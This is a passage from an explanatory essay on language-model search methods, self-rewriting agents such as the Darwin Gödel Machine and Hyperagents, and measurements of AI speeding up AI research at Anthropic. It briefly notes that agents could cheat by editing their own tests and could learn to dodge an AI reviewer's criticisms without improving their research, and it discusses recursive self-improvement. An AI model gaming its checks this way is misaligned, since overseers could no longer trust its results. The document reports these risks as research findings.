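Ran and colleagues tried to remedy this on the molecular task by making the proposals more varied. They raised the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, generated a tenth of the proposals without using earlier molecules, let the model search the web, and had two models make proposals together. Including runs of MCCE, a system that combines several models and trains one of them during the search, there were 65 such runs, and 73.8% of them still showed evidence of collapse.

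That figure needs a baseline. With the same four language models and no added variety, 19 of 20 ExLLM runs showed support, or 95%:

| Method | Runs | Support for collapse | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExLLM unchanged | 20 | 19 | 4.03 |
| Some proposals ignore earlier molecules | 20 | 17 | 4.05 |
| Higher temperature | 15 | 11 | 4.09 |
| Web search | 20 | 13 | 4.11 |
| Two language models | 5 | 4 | 4.17 |
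| MCCE | 5 | 3 | 4.29 |

So added variety reduced the number of runs that met the criteria, but it did much less to improve the scores. Web search closed only about 12% of the gap between the unchanged system and the best known molecule. MCCE closed about 39%, but it differs from ExLLM in other ways too, and five runs is a small sample. Only four of the 65 runs scored above 4.6. Eight of the runs that did not meet the criteria still scored below 4.3, the threshold for a large gap. They were more varied, or kept improving for longer, without finding a very good molecule.

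*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by analyzing the paths that different searches take. The language models that work best make careful local improvements, and novelty helps only when the search stays in regions that are already promising. If the best solution lies outside those regions, the habits that make a model good at refining programs may keep it from getting there.

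### Naming the missing principle

A more direct test is to give the search the principle it is missing. Ran and colleagues described principles from the known reference solutions in a sentence or two, without giving away the solutions. If a search was stuck only because it lacked the idea, this description should help it improve.

On molecules, giving DeepSeek the hint after 40% of its budget raised its average best score from 4.00 to 4.70, and it matched the best known score in all five runs. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 3.98 to 4.49, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen did slightly worse with the hint than without it. When the hint came at the start, GPT-5.4 improved to 4.26, still far short of the best known score, and Qwen again did slightly worse.

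For kernels, Ran and colleagues gave the hint when the search began to narrow. The hint improved 13 of 41 runs, made nine worse and left 19 about the same. Giving it from the start was no better, and those kernels took about 20% longer on average than kernels written without a hint. Models sometimes adopted the expert's principle but couldn't turn it into fast code. This supports the suspicion that many kernels were slow because the models lacked skill as well as ideas.

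A vaguer hint did better. It said that searches on the problem tend to settle early on one approach, and asked for something fundamentally different. When given from the start, it improved 28 of 48 runs, made 12 worse and reduced the kernels' running time by about 14% on average. Unlike the specific hints, it can be written without knowing the answer, so it could be used on an open problem.

### Backtracking and bolder prompts

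Other researchers have built remedies into the search itself. In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) noticed that runs that didn't find a good solution early rarely found one later. They suspect this is partly because the language model reads the record of earlier attempts before each proposal and tends to suggest similar ideas.

Their system, PACEvolve, tracks how much of the remaining gap to a target each improvement closes. Cutting an error from 10 to 9 counts the same as cutting it from 0.10 to 0.09, because both close 10% of the gap to zero. The system keeps a running average of this progress:

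new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × latest progress

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old progress fades. With β = 0.9, momentum halves about every seven steps without an improvement. When momentum falls below a threshold, PACEvolve returns to an earlier point in the search, usually a much earlier one, and removes everything since then from the model's prompt. If several searches run in parallel, it may borrow from a more successful one instead.

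Yan and colleagues tested PACEvolve most thoroughly on one task, recovering an oscillator's equation from data, with ten runs of 1,000 steps per method. Its typical error was about a fifth of the best rival's. When they added the components one at a time, backtracking eliminated the worst results but made the best ones slightly worse, because it used steps that could have gone into refinement. Even with the full system, the typical error was more than 100 times that of the best run, so most runs still ended well short of what the system could do.

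PACEvolve was also used on 16 GPU kernels, where it usually matched or beat its rivals, and on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In the contest, it cut the training time from 142.8 to 140.2 seconds. This is a respectable gain, since contributors had already brought the time down from about 2,700 seconds, but it came from refinements to data loading and settings.

None of these tests measured how many principles the search was using, so they don't show whether backtracking prevents principle-level collapse. Another part of PACEvolve might make this collapse worse. The system discards its least promising ideas and permanently records them to avoid trying them again, so it could rule out a good idea whose first versions were weak.

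Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) describe a simpler remedy in *MadEvolve*, which presents a system that evolves algorithms for cosmology. They found that asking the language model to "improve" a program mostly produced small refinements, while asking for radical and novel approaches led to new kinds of solutions sooner. Specific suggestions about what to change were counterproductive. They report this from their experience developing the system and give no controlled comparison, but it agrees with the effect of wording in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment and with the success of the vague warning in the kernel runs.

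MadEvolve also deals with part of the weak-start problem. A new algorithm often contains numbers that need tuning, such as how much to smooth an image, and poor initial values can make a good idea score poorly. MadEvolve tunes these numbers automatically before it scores the algorithm. This doesn't help if the first version is weak for some other reason, such as clumsy code.

One of MadEvolve's tasks was to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe, where a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The search started from a standard method that scored 0.752 and reached 0.924 after 1,165 generations. It never found iterative reconstruction, a method cosmologists already had, which scored 0.933. When Li and colleagues started a second search from that method, it reached 0.959 in 386 generations.

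## Agents that rewrite their own code

In AlphaEvolve and most similar systems, the program that runs the search stays the same even as it finds better programs. An agent that edits its own code might improve the search as well, because an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at reprogramming itself. Theories of such agents existed before language models made them practical.

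### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a second routine that searches through possible rewrites and proofs. The proofs rest on axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the program can expect over the rest of its life. When the second routine proves that switching to a rewrite now gives higher utility than keeping the current code, the program switches. A rewrite may even replace the routine that searches for proofs.

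Schmidhuber claims that a rewrite proved better than keeping the current code is globally optimal, with "no local maxima", because the value of keeping the current code already includes any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose one rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but rule out a later one worth 150. A hill climber would accept the first rewrite. But if the current code would find the later one, keeping that code has an expected reward of about 150, so the first rewrite cannot be proved better.

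This guarantee covers only rewrites that the machine can prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful rewrites may have no proof. Others have proofs too long to find in time. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore all of these rewrites. In the worst case, it never proves any rewrite useful and keeps its original code forever, even if that code is not a local optimum.

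Almost no useful change to an agent built on a language model can be proved beneficial in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may help one agent and confuse another, depending on the model's training and the task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore don't require a proof and instead test each change on programming tasks.

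Earlier self-modifying programs had often needed a person to judge the changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own rules of thumb but relied heavily on its user to weed out the unproductive ones. Automatic tests remove the need for that user, but they don't provide Schmidhuber's protection against local optima, because they measure only how good an agent is now. Zhang and colleagues use an archive to make up for this.

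### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, which can only show or replace a whole file at a time. The system then works like this:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. Show another model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. This model proposes one general improvement and describes it as a programming task.
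3. Have the parent carry out this task on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents face another 140.
5. If the child can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Then go back to step 1.

The choice of parent depends on the share of tasks an agent solves, a, and on how many working children it already has, n. Its chance of selection is proportional to

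1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent with no children gets a selection weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and 0.047 if it solves 20%, so the search picks the better agent about ten times as often. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight drops to 0.045, and the weaker agent becomes slightly more likely to be picked. Every agent with an imperfect score keeps some chance of selection, so the search can always return to an old branch.

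### Results from 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, agents try to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and in Polyglot they attempt programming exercises in six languages. After 80 iterations, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The changes were sensible engineering. For example, the agents gained an editing tool that could show selected lines and replace a single passage. They also began to attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

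There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. In the Polyglot search, the best agent scored 38.0% on a small sample of tasks, compared with 14.0% for the starting agent. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, probably because the search had partly selected agents that were lucky on the sample, as other searches for scaffolds do. The SWE-bench score may be inflated too, because it comes from tasks that the search also used to choose agents. The model that proposed improvements also had access to the hidden tests for the failed task, though Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and saw no sign of agents memorising answers.

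In the line of agents that led to the SWE-bench winner, the score dropped twice, at iterations 4 and 56. Both times, an agent scored lower than its parent but had descendants that beat all their predecessors. This looks like a search crossing a fitness valley, which the archive is meant to allow. However, chance alone can move a score on 60 tasks by several points, so a small drop doesn't prove that the agent was worse.

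Zhang and colleagues also put other language models into the evolved scaffolds without any further search:

| Benchmark | Language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
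| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench scaffold clearly helped other models. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the scaffold evolved on that benchmark. The Polyglot scaffold helped other models much less, with gains equal to about three more tasks out of 225. The search that produced it may mostly have fixed weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share. The Polyglot scaffold also raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

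One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Newer models have since scored higher. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench no longer measured coding ability well, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

### How much the archive helped

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

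| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The second row is too poor a control to show that the archive is indispensable. That version continues from its latest working agent even when an earlier one was much better, whereas ordinary hill climbing would keep the better one. One bad change can therefore spoil the rest of the run.

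The third row, which appears only in the paper's appendix, is a fairer comparison. It shows a system that imitates SICA, an earlier self-improving agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as always using its best version to make the next change. This greedy search achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so being able to branch from weaker agents added about ten percentage points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot, where eight points is only four tasks.

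The advantage is probably real on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The evidence is weaker for SWE-bench, where Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The last row tests whether the agents' growing skill made them better at improving themselves. When the starting agent made all the changes, the search still achieved around 60% of the full system's gain. Self-improvement helped, but most of the progress didn't depend on it. The full system also cost about twice as much to run as this version, so part of its lead might come from the larger budget.

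### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent's score on programming tasks may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found a mismatch between the two. They therefore estimate an agent's potential by combining the benchmark scores of its descendants. They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology.

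Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks and its three children solve 38%, 35% and 32%. Another agent solves 40%, and its three children solve 45%, 48% and 51%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick the first agent nearly twice as often, because its selection rule uses only the parent's own score and number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second agent, whose children all score higher than it does.

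This brings back part of Schmidhuber's original idea of judging a change by everything that follows from it. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing every agent's true potential would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. In practice, the search can only estimate that potential from the descendants an agent has already produced. A promising agent with a low score and no descendants still has to be selected, by a person or at random, before the search can estimate its potential.

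Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot, with less computing time. They evolved one agent with a small model, GPT-5 mini, then tested it with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, where it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents. This transfer is useful because searching with a small model costs less. But SWE-bench Lite comes from the same larger collection of tasks as the set used in the search, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would do on other kinds of work.

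### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its tasks and its self-modifications both being programming. If its task were writing poetry, an agent that wrote better poems wouldn't necessarily be better at editing its own code. The agents also can't change the step that proposes improvements, which people wrote.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which changes the program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, including how it searches for improvements. Its only initial instruction is to modify any part of the code. The system keeps the archive and a similar rule for choosing parents.

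On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the original system, although nobody had designed them for programming. The team then gave them two other tasks in the same run. One was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The table gives median results from five runs, on papers and a robot task that the search hadn't used:

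| System | Paper decisions | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The rise from 0% to 71% exaggerates what the hyperagents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. An agent that accepted 99% of papers got 49% right, so guessing in the correct format would score about 50%. The improvement from there to 71% is a better measure of what they learned, and a human-designed reviewer scored 63%. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant on either task.

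In the robot task, agents had to write rewards that made the robot walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The final test has a clear local optimum, because standing tall scores fairly well but jumping scores better. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that led the robot to jump, while agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often left it standing. Even a reward function that directly measured height scored only 0.348. The hyperagents did better by changing the objective the robot was trained on, which made jumping easier to find.

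Zhang and colleagues again removed parts of the system. When the meta agent could not change, the median scores were 0% on papers and 0.213 on robots; without the archive, they were 0% and 0.116. The version without an archive has the same flaw as before, since it always continues from the latest agent. The zeros on papers suggest that in most of these runs even the best agent never learned to give valid answers. These comparisons show that the full system overcomes such obstacles more reliably, but they are weaker evidence of how it would compare if every version could give valid answers.

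### Transfer to mathematics grading

The best evidence that hyperagents learned something about improving agents comes from a task that was new to them, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, stopped their meta agents from changing, and let each search produce up to 50 new task agents. The best of these agreed with expert graders on 63% of solutions. When the starting meta agent produced the task agents instead, the median result was 0%.

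They then transferred the two parts separately. The evolved meta agent reached 62%, while the evolved task agent reached only 10%. So the procedure for making improvements carried over, rather than knowledge about papers or robots.

Much of that procedure was record-keeping. One hyperagent had written code to track scores over time and store its conclusions. In one entry, it noted that version 55 was the most accurate judge of papers but too harsh, that version 64 was more balanced, and that version 66 was too lenient, accepting 94% of papers. It proposed combining the strengths of versions 55 and 64. Nobody had told the agent to keep such notes, though programmers and scientists keep similar ones.

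This transfer gave the search a head start but hardly raised its final result. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting with a human-designed grader worked better. The system improved it from 67% to 70% on the test problems and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark.

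Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which they think may be due to the fixed tasks and scores. They also counted iterations rather than the computation used, and an evolved agent may call its language model more often than the starting agent did. Some of the gains may therefore come from using more computation for each answer.

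### What stays fixed

The rule for choosing parents is the easiest fixed part to let the agents change. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the hyperagents rewrite it. In every run, the hyperagents wrote versions of a well-known method that adds a bonus to the scores of rarely chosen candidates. The average test score across the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. None of these differences was statistically significant, and there is no sign yet that the agents can design a better search than people can.

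An agent that could edit its own tests could cheat, so Zhang and colleagues keep the tests out of its reach. But a search with fixed tests selects only for the abilities those tests reward. Adding new, increasingly difficult tasks, as POET does, might help, though something outside the agent would still have to determine what counts as success.

The most important fixed part is the language model. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents change only Σ. The same models also propose and write all the changes, so the tendencies that narrow other language-model searches may narrow these too.

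A better scaffold can still make a large difference. On SWE-bench, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the starting agent's score, but the evolved scaffold tripled the newer model's score. On Polyglot, however, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised its score from 14.2% to 32.0%, which is higher than the search had reached with o3-mini.

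A scaffold can make better use of abilities the model already has, for instance by choosing the best of several attempts. It can go further by splitting a problem into manageable steps or providing tools, so the model's success rate on single attempts isn't a strict limit. But the model still has to understand each step and recognise when something has gone wrong.

The agents write in Python, which can express any computation, so in principle an agent could write the code to train its own successor. The first Darwin Gödel Machine paper mentions this possibility. But the search may not find a design just because Python can express it, as the Evolved Transformer's runs from random designs showed.

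The cost of testing is an even more immediate obstacle. If each candidate required training a new model for $100 million, the 80 candidates in one Darwin Gödel Machine run would cost $8 billion. Training small models instead would make the search affordable, but, as in architecture search, the best design at small scale may not be the best at large scale.

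## AI agents that carry out AI research

An agent without enough compute to train a large language model can still train a small one repeatedly overnight, for a few minutes at a time. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that has an agent do this. It is a simple example of a search over research ideas, where each candidate is something a researcher might try. Searching over research ideas is the most direct way search could lead to general machine intelligence, because each useful discovery can go into the next AI system, which may then be better at finding others.

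### Karpathy's autoresearch

Only three of the program's files matter, according to Garry's List. A person writes one of them, a plain-text file that tells the agent how to go about the research. The agent edits another, which contains the code for training a small language model, and has to leave the third alone. The agent then works like this:

1. Think of a change and make it in the training code.
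2. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
3. Measure the model's loss on text it did not train on.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and otherwise undo it. Then go back to step 1.

Limiting each training run to five minutes allows 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. The limit makes it fair to compare a large model with a small one, since both get the same training time. But a design that needs an hour of training to show its advantage will lose, just as it would in an architecture search with short tests.

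Bansal (2026) reports in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that agents made 110 changes in 12 hours to the code of nanochat, the project behind autoresearch. The changes lowered the loss without slowing training. The time nanochat needs to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 had also fallen from three hours to two within a month, but the agents' 12 hours were only a small part of that month.

A lower loss from the same kind of model is a refinement, and the loop is poorly suited to finding bigger advances. The agent can propose a new architecture, but if the design needs several edits before it beats the old one, the loop will discard it after the first. This is hill climbing with a language model choosing the steps. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy made much the same point to his followers. The system has one agent improving one piece of code along a single path, and he wants a later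 version to resemble a whole research community. He also wrote that agents can work this way on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that can be approximated with less compute, such as by training a smaller network.

In an April 2026 demonstration, Anthropic ran nine of its Claude agents at once on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem was how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap and two human researchers closed 23%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

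This project used an automatic test for scoring. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list it among several projects in which agents have beaten people at raising a fixed score, including one on the speed of training a small language model. They argue that much AI research has no such score to improve.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides a broader measure. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and development tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. In August, Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of this work and "led" 26%, up from less than 1% in February.

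At this level, AL4, the AI "leads" only in the sense that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Somebody has therefore already decided that the task is worth doing. At AL5, the AI would find the problem itself, decide how to address it, and then build, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude does this.

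Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

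The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" toward building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance work on deep learning and alignment. This describes a goal, so we can learn even less from it than from Anthropic's index about how much research AI already does.

Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to research judgement. It compares the next step a model proposes in a research session with the one a person chose. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The measure covers only the next step in a project already under way. gentic.news also reports that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising dead ends.

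Anthropic's researchers also believe they are getting far more done. In March 2026, 130 of them gave a median estimate that the company's best model multiplied their output by about four. By October, users of the newest internal model put the figure at about 12 on average. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats the October answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal Slack polls. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and question framing, and cited its own research showing that people estimate such gains poorly.

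In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic models, this increase means coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. For example, if output is the square root of code multiplied by everything else a researcher does, then eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if models write longer code for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

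### METR's estimate of the speed-up

These figures describe how the work gets done, but don't show whether AI systems are improving faster as a result. To find out, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 people and examining test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

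Their main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. How fast it appears to be rising depends on which models they count and how they analyse the data:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without those models | 1.7 times |
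| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the low figure in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

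METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR's wider range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.2 to 2.6 times.

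Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that in August the company did not believe its models had reached it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR's central estimate of 1.8 is just below two, but the uncertainty is much larger than the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecasting report and now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seems to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

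Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. The problem extends beyond Anthropic, since CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the available data on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release.

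METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveat that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. The twofold figure is therefore decent evidence that AI has sped up improvement that tests can measure, but little evidence that AI is finding new research directions. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

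### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents' search for new directions more directly. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a table of new data differs from the data a prediction model learned from.

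Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for GPUs, and access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' early hypotheses were also sensible, and both authors found them similar to their own first ideas.

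The agents went wrong when they had to decide which ideas to keep. In the data project, the agent tested six approaches with small experiments and ruled out all six within 14 hours. It then spent most of its remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. In the persona project, the agent had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

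The agents also had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started a fresh agent that knew nothing about the failed approach, the equivalent of restarting a hill climb from a new point, but they rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

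Unlike in principle-level collapse, the agent in the data project had no early success to build on. It rejected one idea after another and was left with only a negative result. In both cases, though, the search evaluates each idea by a weak first attempt at it.

A better scaffold might help, such as Station's rule that agents must stay on a chosen direction for a minimum period. Kirgis and colleagues tried a similar rule, telling their agents to explore for 48 hours, but another agent could waive it. The team also repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding system. That agent explored more and used real data, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea properly. Its paper had most of the same faults.

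Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the test. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed one of them toward its negative result. The test also did not include Anthropic's strongest public model, because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. The unreleased models that METR studied are newer still. The results therefore better reflect what public models could do in mid-2026 than what the laboratories have now.

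### Why research is harder to search than code

Autoresearch can run and score about 1,700 experiments in six days, while each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced one paper in that time, which the experts graded once. A search over 80 papers, the number of candidates in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, would cost up to $240,000 in model use alone. It would also need experts who could spend days reviewing each paper.

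The agents could run quick experiments along the way, but these are harder to interpret than a program's score. The evaluator detects an invalid circle packing at once, but when an experiment finds no effect, the idea may be wrong, the code may have a mistake, or the dataset may be too small. If an experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that tests each idea once will discard 70% of the good ones. Five independent tests would reduce this to 17%, but would also produce more false alarms and take five times as long.

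Peer review is not a reliable score either. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A search that selected research by conference acceptance would therefore often select lucky papers, just as the scaffold searches selected lucky scaffolds by relying on single tests. Because generating papers costs little, a developer can also submit many and report only the ones accepted.

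An AI reviewer that could tell good research from bad would let the search score its results quickly and cheaply. Kirgis and colleagues think their results offer some hope for this, since the AI reviews agreed with the experts on many weaknesses. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews also listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. Training agents to satisfy such a reviewer could teach them to avoid its usual criticisms without improving the research.

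### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

A feedback loop lasts only if each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the research gets harder. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next three generations take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, and the total time never exceeds three years, however many generations follow. But if each generation also requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, every generation takes 12 months.

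A single twofold speed-up is compatible with either outcome. METR saw no clear sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The Indian Express reports that AI's share of the acceleration seems to have grown over time. A feedback loop would produce this growth, but a year of data is too little to show that the growth will continue.

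The parts of research that AI does not speed up can also limit the speed of the whole. If people need a fifth of the original time to choose projects and check results, research can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Anthropic already has a version of this problem, because its models write code so quickly that human review has become the constraint. The company might automate review too, but choosing projects is closer to what the agents did badly in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

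In a 2026 report on the economics of self-improvement, discussed by Kirgis and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute distinguish a speed-up in narrow capabilities from one across the full range of research skills. They call for more data on how AI compares with human researchers across that range. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated. They propose also tracking other measures, such as the share of AI research spending that goes to capital.

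Faster refinement might still be enough to keep AI improving for some time. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well. If most of it is raising scores, agents could speed up progress a great deal without proposing new directions. People would still have to find the next change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers.

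## Whether today's model designs are themselves a local optimum

Faster refinement would be enough if refining today's designs eventually led to general intelligence, but several well-known researchers doubt that it will. They think the whole field is moving toward a local optimum, in which case AI agents that speed up research may only help the field reach that optimum sooner.

### The claim and its parts

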